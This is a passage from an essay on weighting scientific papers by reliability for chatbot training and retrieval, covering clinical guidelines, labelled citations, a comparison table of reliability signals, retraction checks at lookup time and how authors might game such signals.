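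Clinical guidelines also turn the evidence into recommendations and often grade its strength. Hernández Cano and colleagues included about 46,000 guidelines, roughly 0.2% of the tokens, in the corpus for the final Meditron models. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, adding guidelines and PubMed abstracts to a mixture of papers and general text raised the average score from 56.2% to 58.9%.

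Almost all of that gain came from PubMedQA, whose questions are based on PubMed abstracts, so the abstracts probably produced most of it. The trial doesn't show what the guidelines contributed. At 0.2% of the corpus, they would need a weight of about 10 to reach 2% of the training tokens, and they still wouldn't cover most of science. Old guidelines can also recommend treatments that failed in later clinical trials, so a developer would need to remove superseded versions or label them with their dates.

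Citations could supply a signal for more fields if software classified how each one treats the cited paper. The citation index scite, for example, labels citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning a paper. Counts of these labels would be more informative than a plain citation count, but they depend on authors discussing failed replications, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found they rarely do. A discredited paper could therefore keep a good record, and new papers couldn't be scored until others had cited them.

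| Signal | How well it identifies sound findings | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasts | Right about 70% of the time in SCORE | Papers that experts have assessed | About $200 a paper |
| Machine forecasts | No skill to moderate skill | Tested only in social and behavioural science | Low |
| P-values and sample sizes | Similar to betting markets in one comparison | Papers with statistical tests | Very low |
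| Registered reports | Much less selection, little direct evidence on replication | Very few papers | Very low |
| Shared data and code | Useful for finding errors in calculations | About a quarter of papers in SCORE | Low |
| Retractions | Usually a clear warning | A tiny share of papers | Very low |
| Reviews and guidelines | Often better than a single study | Well-studied questions, especially in medicine | Low |
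| Labelled citations | Failures often go unmentioned | Papers with enough citations | Moderate |

### Weighting papers when the model looks them up

All these signals change over time, but a pretraining weight can't change after training ends. If *Nature* retracted the depression paper a month later, the model would keep whatever it had learned until the developer trained it further or replaced it. A chatbot that searches for papers before answering could check them against a retraction database and exclude a retracted paper on the day the notice appeared.

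Checking papers when a chatbot retrieves them also takes less work. A developer who weights a corpus has to score millions of papers, most of which no user will ever ask about. A chatbot that finds ten papers for a question has to score only those ten, so it could check each one more thoroughly, for instance by reading the methods section and searching for later replications.

The search system could then rank papers by relevance multiplied by reliability. Suppose the *Nature* paper scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for reliability, while the specialist paper scores 0.8 and 0.6. The products are 0.27 and 0.48, so the specialist paper comes first. The chatbot can still show the user both papers and explain why it rated one more reliable. *Med-R²* and *Med-R³* similarly rank medical evidence by type of study.

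Looking papers up doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked them, and the research tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested handled retracted papers badly. Prestige can also affect which papers a search engine returns. Lee thinks journal impact factor probably affects which articles Google Scholar treats as relevant. If so, the specialist paper might never reach the chatbot.

Repetition is a problem here too, as Schuster and colleagues' experiments showed. If the search returns the *Nature* paper and four others that only cite its result, the model may treat them as five independent findings. The system would need to group papers that rely on the same data before weighting them. Weighting search results also doesn't help when the chatbot answers without searching, so pretraining still matters.

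### Gaming the signal

Authors and publishers would have a reason to manipulate any signal that determined what chatbots repeat. Paper mills could easily invent a sample of 5,000 people and a p-value of 0.00001. Companies could post a preregistration after seeing their results, or have friendly authors add supportive citations.

Some ways of setting the weights would limit manipulation. Vu and Faridani estimate that findings with p-values of 0.06 and 0.049 are almost equally likely to replicate. A weight that changed smoothly with the p-value would therefore give researchers little reason to nudge a result below 0.05, whereas a cut-off there would give them a strong one. Registered reports are harder to manipulate because the journal agrees to publish before the results exist, though a dishonest author can still make up the data.

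Random checks would make cheating riskier. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated two randomly chosen experiments from the middle of the price range to give traders a reason to bet honestly on every study. A developer could similarly pay for independent replications of a random sample of highly weighted papers each year. The results would show whether the score still predicted anything, and authors could not know in advance which papers the developer would test.
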